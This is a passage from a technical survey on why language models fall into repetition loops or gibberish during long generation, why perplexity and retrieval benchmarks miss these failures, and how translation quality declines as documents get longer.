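Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but something else has to produce the first repeats. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) traces them to steps that a model has learned badly. Suppose the training texts take an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability p, and a hard but useful step with probability 1 − p. If the model can't tell which of n possible hard steps is right, it does best in training by giving each one a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the right step gets only 0.14, compared with 0.3 for restating the fact. A model that always takes the likeliest step will therefore restate the fact, face the same choice and restate it again.

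The researchers reproduced this with a small model trained on walks through a simple maze. At a junction with five branches, the training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. The model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

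Results from real reasoning models fit this account. When models in one Qwen family solved competition mathematics problems by always choosing the most likely token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the model that supplied its training answers, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). In translation, the hard step might be finding the next source sentence and the easy step might be repeating the last translated sentence, but these experiments did not cover translation.

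Duan's group, by contrast, found no significant link between looping and model size. Their test, called LoopBench, consists of 700 calculations and puzzles chosen to provoke loops. Their figures for three Qwen3 models suggest why the two results differ:

| Model | Loops of repeated statements | Loops of repeated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

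Larger models produced fewer statement loops but more digit loops, so the total hardly changed. Digit loops arise in long calculations where some repetition is correct, as in 0.0000. Statement loops are probably a better indicator of how model size affects repetition in prose.

Exposure bias can also lead to repetition or gibberish, because a model can build on its own mistakes. In one example from Pipis's group, a model counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 made an error, reached a contradiction and started over, then went through the same cycle with the same error several times.

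Part of the model's preference for one branch came from what it had learned, not from copying its own output. In a second version of the maze, the training walks took all five branches equally often. The trained model still favoured the same branch on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, whereas independent errors would give about 20%. Its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the model never acted on it.

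The maze experiment also showed that a loop can persist without reinforcing itself. In the first version, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant however long the loop lasted. It climbed towards 1 only after the researchers made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. Pre-training data contains some passages that repeat many times, and a similarly small share of such passages might teach a large model to continue a loop.

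A loop can begin with repeated ideas rather than repeated sentences. Duan's group found that reasoning models first repeated the same ideas in different words, with frequent restarts such as "But" and "Wait", before they began repeating sentences.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. This gives self-reinforcement its full effect, because a repeated token is picked every time even if it is only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

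Beam search also favours loops, because it keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability. A hundred repeated tokens at 0.999 each have a joint probability of 0.90, while a hundred tokens of fresh text at 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁵². The same preference can make a translation too short, since every added token multiplies the total by a number below one. In earlier translation research cited by He and colleagues, models gave their best score to an empty translation.

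Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes these probabilities more even, and setting it to zero amounts to greedy decoding. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found strong self-reinforcement under greedy decoding and much less under sampling. In all the reasoning models that Pipis's group tested, loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

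Sampling can break loops, though Duan's group still saw digit loops at temperature 1. But sampling doesn't fix what the model failed to learn. In a version of the first maze that included some exploration, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. At very high temperatures, the model sometimes chose moves that did not exist.

Researchers had described such loops by 2018. According to Pipis and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Holtzman and others drew wide attention to them under the name neural text degeneration, and showed that beam search and low-temperature sampling led to bland, repetitive text. Later researchers added training that penalises repeats, and linked a model's repetition to repetition in its training data. Looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training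 texts contain a lot of backtracking.

Even in the earlier period, long outputs did not always repeat more. *Suri* (2024) fine-tuned models for long writing and found no rise in repeated five-word phrases after the first 2,048 tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that the recent Qwen3.8-27B still repeated itself in 2 of 10 samples on one long Chinese task. An earlier check with three samples had found no repetition, so a small test can easily miss an occasional loop.

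### LoopGuard and the key-value cache

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, tested what happens when software removes repeated text from a model's view. They wrote 500 prompts designed to cause loops and called the set LoopBench, the same name as Duan's unrelated benchmark. In 300 prompts, the model has to extract names from long, messy news transcripts into a strict format. In the other 200, it has to draft an interpretation of a long story, correct it, expand it and repeat. Decoding was greedy, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. They counted an output as a loop if it had a very narrow vocabulary, compressed unusually well and ran almost to the limit.

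The variety of words stayed high at first, dropped sharply at one point and never recovered. The researchers also plotted survival curves, which show the share of runs that have not collapsed after a given number of tokens. Smaller models collapsed earlier and more often than larger ones. In the looping models, some attention heads kept attending to a narrow stretch of recent text.

Xu's group explain mathematically why this state is stable. Suppose the text repeats every P tokens. The query at position t is then almost the same as the one at t − P, and likewise for the keys at i and i − P. With RoPE, position affects an attention score only through the distance between query and key. That distance is t − i for both pairs, so they get almost the same score, and each cycle nearly repeats the attention pattern of the previous one. This argument holds at any position, inside or outside the training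 length, as long as attention stays on the repeated text.

A complete key-value cache can't cause the breakdown, although the paper also lists the cache as a cause. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Without it, the model would recompute the same values, apart from rounding, and should loop in the same way.

Discarding tokens from the cache to save memory seems to make loops somewhat more common, and slightly more so when attention determines which tokens are kept. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are likely to be the repeated ones. On the story prompts, it raised the loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 94.7% to 100% for Llama 3.2 1B. StreamingLLM, which keeps the first and the most recent tokens regardless of attention, raised the rates to 97.2% and 98.4%. On the news prompts, every run looped whether or not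 the cache discarded tokens, so those prompts can't show a difference.

LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: a narrow vocabulary, text that compresses well and a long streak of very confident predictions. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated text from the end of the cache. The model keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the distant text and some of the recent text that did not repeat. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text.

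| Prompts | Model | Loop rate, full cache | Loop rate, LoopGuard | Mean length, full cache | Mean length, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| News | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Story | Qwen3 1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Story | Llama 3.2 1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

This is better evidence about the mechanism than a picture of attention weights, because the researchers changed what the model could attend to and the loops stopped. The outputs also began to end on their own, which fits the idea that the loop was suppressing the end-of-text token. The timing of the deletions mattered. Pruning the cache continually left a loop rate of 79.8%, and acting on confidence alone left 35.4%.

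LoopGuard rarely ended the repetition permanently. Most outputs needed three to five interventions, mainly between 800 and 1,300 tokens, so the original cause of the loop evidently remained. The loop tests did not measure the quality of the extracted names or interpretations. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly above the full cache's 50.5. Translation would be a harder test, because LoopGuard's cache kept only 1,024 tokens and a translator needs every sentence of the source.

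These prompts are designed to provoke loops, so their very high loop rates are a poor guide to how often a model, particularly a large one, loops in ordinary use. On Duan's tasks, which have the same aim, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in 5% to 7% of responses, and neither looped on a standard mathematics competition.

### Unstable length and the story that lost its grammar

VOLTBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, measures how much output length varies when a model answers the same request five times. Its tasks include stories, diaries, customer-service dialogues and descriptions of buildings, as well as Python functions, formulas and made-up company profiles. Each comes in English and Chinese, at several levels of difficulty, with 5 to 500 sections. Models failed about half the time on requests of up to 50 sections, and all of them failed beyond that.

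These are the results for the 100-section story, with its target of about 20,000 words:

| Model | Mean length in words | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 350 | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 445 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 1,291 | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% |
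| LongWriter 8B | 6,320 | 45.4% |

Small variation can mean that a model fails the same way every time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The most variable models, LongWriter and Falcon3-Mamba, mostly failed by stopping early or looping. Some figures need caution because the paper gives Llama 3.1 8B's length accuracy on the 100-section task as 1.7% in one place and 48.3% in another.

In one case study, a long story degrades in stages. The first 18 chapters are normal. In chapters 19 and 20, articles, conjunctions and full stops mostly disappear, leaving strings such as "restoration progress evident visibly transformed landscapes". In chapter 21, the text becomes an endless list of compliments, with "greatly esteemed" repeated among near-synonyms.

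He et al. attribute this to "attention collapse", in which the model stops attending to its instructions. They measured the average attention that each new token paid to the instructions in the prompt. When Qwen2.5 3B wrote a 40-section diary, this attention spiked at the start of each section for about the first 1,500 tokens, then fell to almost nothing, and the text became repetitive. Qwen2.5 7B skipped to the last section just after an unusually large spike at about token 750.

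The researchers describe these traces as correlational. The loop might begin first and cause attention to the instructions to fall, because repeated text draws attention away from them. Some decline is also inevitable as attention spreads over a longer context. The case study of the story includes no attention trace, so its diagnosis is based on resemblance to other failures.

Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that attention collapse can't explain Falcon3-Mamba's failures, because the model has no attention heads. Its output length varied more than that of any other model in the table. Attention collapse might still explain other models' failures.

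In a second measurement, the similarity between Qwen2.5 7B's internal state and its state at token 100 fell from 0.74 at 2,000 tokens to 0.30 at 5,000. With the group's own decoding method, which boosts the next section heading when it is due and blocks early endings, the similarity levelled off at about 0.68 and the attention spikes returned. The experiment shows that the method keeps the model on task. But because forcing a heading into the text could itself produce a spike, it doesn't show that lost attention caused the model to go off task.

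The method averaged 15,651 words on the 100-section task. The paper calls this a 148% gain over the base model, but that figure matches the gain over LongWriter. The actual base model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 445 words.

A repetition penalty might also explain the missing grammar in chapters 19 and 20. This common decoding setting lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In a long text, those include "the", "and" and the full stop, so the model might start to avoid them. He and colleagues tested such a penalty elsewhere in the paper, but the case study doesn't include the model's name or settings, so this explanation remains a guess.

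### How gibberish differs from a loop

In a loop, the model assigns almost all the probability to one token at each step. Gibberish probably occurs when the probability is spread over many poor candidates. One possible cause of gibberish is that attention fails beyond the training length. An attention head often has nothing useful to retrieve, but its weights must still sum to one, so it puts most of the weight on a token that carries little meaning, usually the first in the context. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

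Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, found that this arrangement breaks down in Llama 3 8B. Up to the training length of 8,000 tokens, the model's queries and keys pointed in roughly opposite directions, so most scores were negative and the sink received most of the attention weight. On longer texts, RoPE's rotations scattered these directions until unrelated queries and keys began to match. The sink's weight then fell towards zero, and heads passed on information from the wrong tokens.

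A model that mixes in irrelevant tokens at every step could well write word salad, but this is an inference, because the paper's tests covered retrieval, question answering and similar tasks, not long outputs. In the loops that Duan's group examined, by contrast, attention stayed on the sink and the recent text, so the sink had not failed.

If this account is right, gibberish that begins just past the training length suggests missing or faulty rescaling. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000-token texts scored 39.7 on RULER at that length. At 8,000 tokens, it scored 0.01 without YaRN and 35.6 with it. Wertheimer and colleagues argue that YaRN and position interpolation keep the sink working by limiting how far the slow pairs turn.

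Gibberish can also arise at any length when sampling at high temperature happens to pick a few unlikely tokens. These tokens stay in the context, which no longer resembles the coherent text the model was trained on, so its next predictions may get worse. This is exposure bias, and it can happen without any repetition. Gibberish may also turn into a loop, as in the story above. *Repetitions are not all alike* describes repetition as a fallback when a model is uncertain what comes next, and one that is more common in smaller models.

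### What context extension adds

A longer window allows longer outputs, which have more chances to fall into a loop even if extending the window does no damage. Suppose 2% of the outputs that aren't already looping start to loop in every 1,000 tokens, and none escape. After 8,000 tokens, 15% of outputs would be looping, and after 32,000, 48%. A model that loops more at 32,000 tokens than its predecessor did at 8,000 may therefore be no less stable. To tell whether extension caused the looping, researchers have to compare the same model before and after extension at equal output lengths.

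*Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made part of this comparison. The researchers multiplied the RoPE base of Llama 3 8B by factors from 4 to 64. They then fine-tuned one copy of each version, including the original, on shorter mathematical solutions and another copy on longer ones. Across the two kinds of training, the version with the original base averaged 12,089 tokens per answer, well past its 8,000-token window. The others averaged between 9,007 and 9,498 tokens and were more accurate. Extending the window before this training seems to have reduced runaway outputs.

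Changing the base without further training had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which has a 4,000-token window. Multiplying the base by 16 raised its average answer length from 2,037 to 4,579 tokens and cut its accuracy from 81.9% to 65.2%. With only the base changed, Llama 3 8B also became less accurate, but its answers got shorter.

These results suggest that rescaling can harm a model until training repairs it, but they don't show how many of the long answers were loops. The researchers deducted a point for each repetitive answer in their retrieval test, but they report only the combined score. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also compares one small model at several extended context lengths. The model's scores improved up to an intermediate length and then declined, but they come from language modelling and short-answer tasks, so they don't show how often the model loops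 either.

A direct test could use documents short enough for the source and its translation to fit in the original window. Researchers would translate them many times with four versions of the model: the original, one rescaled without further training, one rescaled and trained on long texts, and one trained on the same texts without rescaling. The last version is needed because the new texts alone might change how often a model loops. If the rescaled versions looped more than the other two, that would point to the position encoding. Beyond the original window, unfamiliar positions alone can make the unextended model fail, so a similar model trained at the longer length from the start would be a better baseline.

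## Why can a model pass perplexity and retrieval tests and still fail?

A model can pass perplexity and retrieval tests and still fail at long outputs because neither test requires it to write a long output. Perplexity is an average over text somebody else wrote, and a retrieval test usually needs an answer of a few words. Harder versions of both are now fairly good predictors of how well a model reads long text, but a model that starts looping after writing 3,000 tokens can still pass them.

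### How an average hides a local failure

To compute perplexity, software records the probability p that the model gave to each actual token of a text, given all the tokens before it. The cost of that token is −ln p, in units called nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cost over n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 7 on a text of 32,768 tokens, and then a fault raises its loss on each of the last 1,000 tokens by 2 nats. The probability it assigns to each of those tokens falls by a factor of 7.4, and its perplexity over that stretch rises from 7 to 52. But the average loss over the whole text rises by only 2,000/32,768, or 0.061 nats, so the overall perplexity rises from 7 to 7.4, or about 6%.

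The affected tokens may also be few and scattered. Most tokens in a long text are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so a model can have low perplexity without using the rest. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, with its 4,096-token window, had perplexity comparable to that of models with long windows. In a more extreme case, Men's model with a RoPE base of 500 had low perplexity but could not retrieve anything from 1,000 tokens.

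Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can become less sensitive to a mistake as the text gets longer. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies one string with complete certainty however long it gets, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and its average loss per token on that other string approaches zero as the length grows. In their experiments, one string was all zeros and the other ended in a one. If the model gives that final one a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0002 nats to the average over 32,768 tokens. Training uses the same average, so the model gets almost no signal to correct the error.

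Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Another answers 85% correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.85. The first has a perplexity of 1.60 and the second 1.53, so choosing the model with the lower perplexity means choosing the less accurate one. In tests on a simple counting task, Veličković and colleagues found that this happened mainly when the test data differed from the training data. Test texts longer than any in the training data are one example of such a difference.

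An improvement in perplexity can also mislead. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, joined short calculations into texts of up to 16,384 tokens and scored Llama 2 7B on them. Past the model's training length, its perplexity was over 100. Position interpolation cut this to 15.4 at the greatest lengths, but perplexity on the digits of the answers alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that random guessing would give. The overall figure could also have revealed the problem if compared with the unmodified model's perplexity of about 2 on the same material within its window.

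Perplexity can also fail to show which of several models handles long text better. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data and extended their context windows in the same way. On HELMET, a suite of long-text tasks, the models' scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Training loss at the end of the extension, which is the logarithm of perplexity on the training text, explained only 6% of that variation. The number of design choices each model had from a set of four, which included sharing keys between attention heads, explained 67%. The researchers left out the HELMET tasks that need long outputs because the models were too weak for them.

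### Scoring text that the model did not write

Perplexity tests use teacher forcing, which rules out loops. If a model tends to repeat the sentence "Floods damaged two piers in 1954", its loss rises by a few nats at the first token where the reference text differs, and it then continues from the reference text. In free-running generation, the same tendency could have made it repeat that sentence for the rest of the document. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie scored their calculations in a single pass so that the model's errors would not build up. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of position, but it excludes the build-up of errors that makes long outputs collapse.

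Measuring perplexity on the model's own output doesn't solve the problem, because a model assigns high probability to its own loops. If an output has 1,000 tokens of ordinary text at a perplexity of 7, followed by 9,000 looping tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, its overall perplexity is 1.2, far lower than that of a good translation. Veličković and colleagues recall that Holtzman's comparison of decoding methods had already shown a milder form of this, in which the model assigned higher probability to the beam-search text than to the better text from sampling.

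### Finding a needle

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, requires a model to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text. In *RULER*'s version, the hidden sentence assigns a "magic number" to a keyword, and the surrounding text can be a set of essays. A question at the end repeats the keyword, and the model has to answer with the number.

A retrieval test checks whether a model can reach distant text, which it must do to translate a long document. But the answer is only a few tokens long, and most of the loops in the LoopGuard experiments didn't need intervention until after about 800 tokens. The question also contains the word to look for, whereas a model that is translating has to work out the next source sentence from its own output so far, so one mistake can lead to more.

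A long output also needs many retrievals in a row. A model that finds the right sentence 99% of the time looks nearly perfect on a needle test. If it translated a 400-sentence document with the same reliability and independent errors, it would miss four sentences on average and produce a complete translation only about 2% of the time.

Needles are also easier to spot among unrelated essays than a source sentence is among thousands of similar ones. *RULER* includes harder versions of the test that are closer to this. Yi-34B, which has a 200,000-token window, was almost perfect on the standard test. Its score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the haystack consisted entirely of other needles, and it often returned a number from near the right place. Asking for eight numbers instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. When several numbers shared a keyword, it often repeated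 some and left others out, a small-scale version of the repetitions and omissions in a bad translation.

### RULER's tasks and its pass mark

RULER has 13 tasks in four groups, one of which is needle retrieval. In the second group, models follow chains of variables (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, and so on) and list every name that ends up with a given value. In the third, they pick out the most common words in a long list, as a stand-in for summarising. In the fourth, they answer questions about one passage hidden among many irrelevant ones. Each model gets 500 examples per task at each tested length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

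The threshold for effective length, Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens, is 85.6%. These results from 2024 show how much depends on that threshold:

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
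| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B missed the threshold by less than a point at 64,000 tokens, so its effective length is half that of GLM4, which scored two points higher. LWM has no effective length because it starts below the threshold, yet it beat Qwen2 72B by 11 points at 128,000 tokens. The full set of scores is therefore more informative than the effective length alone.

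RULER's scoring also makes it a poor detector of breakdowns. The prompt includes the beginning of the answer, which discourages refusals and explanations, and the software only checks whether the expected words or numbers appear. An output that gave the right number and then looped would get full marks. When the researchers read the answers, they did find something like a breakdown, which the score alone would show only as wrong answers. On the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi-34B's output was copied from the worked example in the prompt, which never happened on short inputs.

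RULER's developers call it a convenient check and advise against preferring it to realistic tasks, because they could not confirm that its artificial tasks predict performance on real ones. The same caution applies to the gains from STRING, because they were mostly on retrieval.

### What the ProLong study used instead

In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) rejected both perplexity and the simple needle test as guides for choosing between training recipes. Their final model, ProLong, is a version of Llama 3 8B with its context window extended from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

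To test the needle score, one study reproduced an earlier recipe whose developers had relied on needle tests and perplexity. It compared the resulting model with two of Meta's own long-context models on three HELMET tasks: looking up values in a long list, answering questions from retrieved documents, and ranking search results by relevance.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, earlier recipe | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
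|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Look-up | 95.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Questions | 52.1 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Ranking | 23.1 | 37.0 | 49.2 |

The needle test could not separate the three models, although the best ranked search results more than twice as well as the worst.

Perplexity favored a training mix that did worse on long-text tasks. The group varied the share of long documents in the training data and measured perplexity on the last 32,000 tokens of 64,000-token book passages. Perplexity kept improving as the share rose to 100%, but the average score on long-text tasks was best at 60% and fell clearly when all the data was long. Scoring only the second half of each passage kept tokens with little preceding text out of the average, but that precaution didn't prevent the mismatch.

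Gao and colleagues instead averaged scores on six kinds of HELMET task at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Three are in the table, and the others were learning a classification scheme from many examples, answering questions about a book and summarising legal documents. They also ran five short-text tests to check that extending the context window had not damaged ordinary abilities.

The researchers ran the long-text tests only after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good answers. In one experiment, they tested a model at several points during long-context training. Before instruction tuning, its scores on ranking and on answering questions from retrieved documents showed little or no clear improvement. When they applied the same instruction tuning at each point, the scores rose with the amount of long-context training. A likely reason is that an untuned model tends to continue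 a text instead of carrying out a request, so the test partly measures whether it recognises the task. According to the researchers, a model without this tuning would fail completely at answering questions about books and at summarising.

Instruction tuning could reverse which training recipe did best. Models trained with a high share of long data did better on look-up and document questions than those trained with a lower share before tuning, but much worse after it. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on long documents is a poor starting point for general instruction tuning.

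ProLong's evaluation still mostly tests reading. Its instruction data came from UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100. Adding artificial long-document examples lowered the average score, from 55.7 to 54.1 when they made up 1% of the data. The ProLong team concluded that short instruction data is enough for good long-context performance. This is doubtful for long outputs, because in Bai's experiments a model's maximum output length followed the longest answers in its fine-tuning data. ProLong could therefore be excellent at answering questions about a book but unable to translate it.

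### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* reports that by 2024, several research groups had found no link between models' perplexity on long texts and their understanding of them. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the way perplexity averages over all tokens. If a contract names a small supplier on page 1 and again on page 60, the second mention is nearly impossible to predict from page 59 alone, but easy for a model that can use page 1. Only tokens like this one show whether the model uses distant context.

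LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on only the tokens that depend on distant context. A second, capable model identifies these by predicting each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the 4,096 tokens or so before it. A token is selected if the full context makes it at least 7.4 times as likely (2 nats) and gives it a probability above 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full context. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition.

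Lower perplexity is better, so a good perplexity measure should have a strong negative correlation with benchmark scores. Ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 with three long-context benchmarks, while LongPPL had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84. LongPPL stopped distinguishing between models when each model selected the tokens it was scored on, so it matters which model selects them.

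*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used LongPPL to track training. A formula derived from small models predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for models over three times larger, with an average error below 2%. RULER scores also kept rising during one training run of about 100 billion tokens. The paper cites other research in which task scores levelled off while probability-based measures were still changing, so LongPPL may show progress that a benchmark misses.

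LongPPL fixes the averaging but keeps teacher forcing. Its high correlations are with three benchmarks that consist mainly of short-answer tasks, so they are evidence about reading long contexts, not long generation.

### Where these tests stand in 2026

Developers still report ordinary perplexity, but more carefully. *Jet-Long* (2026), a method for extending context windows, reports perplexity on 100 books alongside RULER and HELMET results. It scores only the 1,024 tokens that follow each context, at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens. This would expose the fault in the first example, where the last 1,000 tokens went wrong, because the average leaves out earlier tokens. But it would still combine the few tokens that need distant context with the many that don't.

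Parts of RULER are now too easy for the strongest models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens, and replaced RULER's word-counting tasks because frontier models already scored close to the maximum. For retrieval, it used a test with eight needles that refer to one another, and models still struggled with long inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 88.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 85.0 when averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 47.3 and 49.7 when averaged up to a million. The longer average gives half its weight to lengths above 512,000 tokens.

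Overall scores fell by 24% on average between the two ranges. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode. Newer models may do better. ATLAS also supports Gao's argument for testing realistic tasks. Up to 128,000 tokens, scores on basic operations such as retrieval accounted for only 61% of the variation in scores on applied tasks such as answering questions and understanding code. One model's rank on basic operations differed by 12 places from its rank on applied tasks.

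Most ATLAS tasks need only a short answer. Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summaries because they had no reliable way to score them. Word overlap reflects a summary's quality poorly, and scores from a judging model depend on the model's version.

### Tests that require long outputs

When a model has to write at length, checking the result becomes the hard part. The simplest property to check is length. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes LIFEBench as a set of 10,800 requests that combine 360 prompts with three kinds of length instruction and ten target lengths. The requests cover question answering, summaries, reasoning and creative writing, in English and Chinese. Because each request states a length, software can catch an output that stops early or runs on. But a length check can't distinguish 8,000 good words from 2,000 good words followed by 6,000 words of repetition.

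Tests that prescribe the output's structure can check more than perplexity or retrieval tests. In LongProc, as He and colleagues describe it, models collect information scattered through the input and write it out in a set format. Missing or repeated entries should be easy to find in such an output. But the output is closer to a table than to prose, so a model could do well and still become ungrammatical in a long story. VOLTBench, He and colleagues' own benchmark, also runs each request several times.

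Few tests combine long input with long output, as translation does. *LongWeave* (2025) does so with tasks such as analysing sales reports and writing news articles from long source material. The quality of long outputs fell markedly as the inputs grew. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, did well, but smaller reasoning models often failed to finish their preliminary reasoning and repeatedly copied large chunks of the input until they hit the token limit. A needle test would probably have missed this fault because it appeared when the models had to produce a long piece of work.

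To evaluate free-form writing, researchers often use another model as a judge. A judge can detect problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a plot that stops making sense, but judges also struggle with long texts. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They performed significantly worse on long texts than their high overall scores suggested, and their accuracy varied with where an error occurred. A judge that is less accurate in certain positions could fail to notice that a passage is missing from the middle of an otherwise fluent output.

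A test's token limit can also make its results hard to interpret, because an output that reaches the limit may have broken down or may be a good answer that needed more room. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) separated the two by running the same evaluation with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. For versions of a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the share of cut-off answers hardly changed, so most of the answers cut off at 32,000 tokens had not been close to finishing. Repetition loops would produce this pattern, but confirming that they did would require reading the outputs.

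## What happens to a translation as the document gets longer?

Translations usually get worse as the model translates more text in one pass. The decline is often slow at first and then steep, once outputs begin to repeat themselves or stop early. In the older models that researchers have studied most closely, it starts within a few thousand tokens. The main cause seems to be that these models learned translation from single sentences, not that their context windows were too small. Some current models maintain quality for 16,000 tokens or more, but several still fail at book length.

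### The same talks in longer and longer pieces

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the length of the text. They took 52 English TED talks with French translations, from the 2014 to 2017 test sets, and cut them into pseudo-documents, which are runs of consecutive sentences up to a chosen length. That length ranged from a single sentence to 2,048 tokens. A model translated each piece separately, and the researchers joined the results back into complete talks before scoring them, so every score covers the same talks.

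The researchers tested two models. NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 600 million parameters, numbers positions from the start of the text and does not use RoPE. TowerBase, which has 7 billion parameters, is a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation data, mostly isolated sentences. It uses RoPE and has a window of 4,096 tokens. The researchers also fine-tuned both models on other TED talks, cut into pieces of up to 1,024 tokens.

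The scores in the table are for the 2014 talks and use a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 100. The last column covers all four years and shows the share of outputs from untuned TowerBase that contain a long repeated phrase.

| Longest piece, in source tokens | TowerBase | TowerBase, tuned on talks | NLLB | NLLB, tuned on talks | TowerBase outputs with long repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 43.4 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 44.2 | – |
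| 256 | 44.0 | 46.3 | 33.9 | 43.2 | 1% |
| 512 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 14.6 | 42.9 | 5% |
| 768 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 7.3 | 43.5 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 38.5 | 43.9 | 8.8 | 42.6 | 30% |
| 1,200 | 37.4 | 43.2 | – | 38.3 | 29% |
| 1,600 | 33.3 | 41.6 | – | 31.5 | 45% |
| 2,048 | 24.0 | 34.4 | – | 27.4 | 64% |

The two untuned models failed in different ways. BLEU penalizes short outputs by multiplying the score by a factor that is 1 at full length and smaller for shorter outputs. NLLB's factor fell from 0.97 for single sentences to 0.27 at 768 tokens, which corresponds to an output less than half as long as the reference. At that setting, 1,618 of the 5,103 source sentences had no counterpart in NLLB's translation. TowerBase's translation was missing only 65, and its factor barely changed, from 0.98 for single sentences to 0.97 at 2,048 tokens. Its outputs were about the right length, but more and more of them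 contained repeated text.

Longer outputs have more chances to contain a repeat, but that explains little of the rise. The pieces at the 2,048-token setting are on average about six times as long as those at the 256-token setting. If repeats had stayed equally common per token, about 6% of the longest outputs would have contained one, but 64% did.

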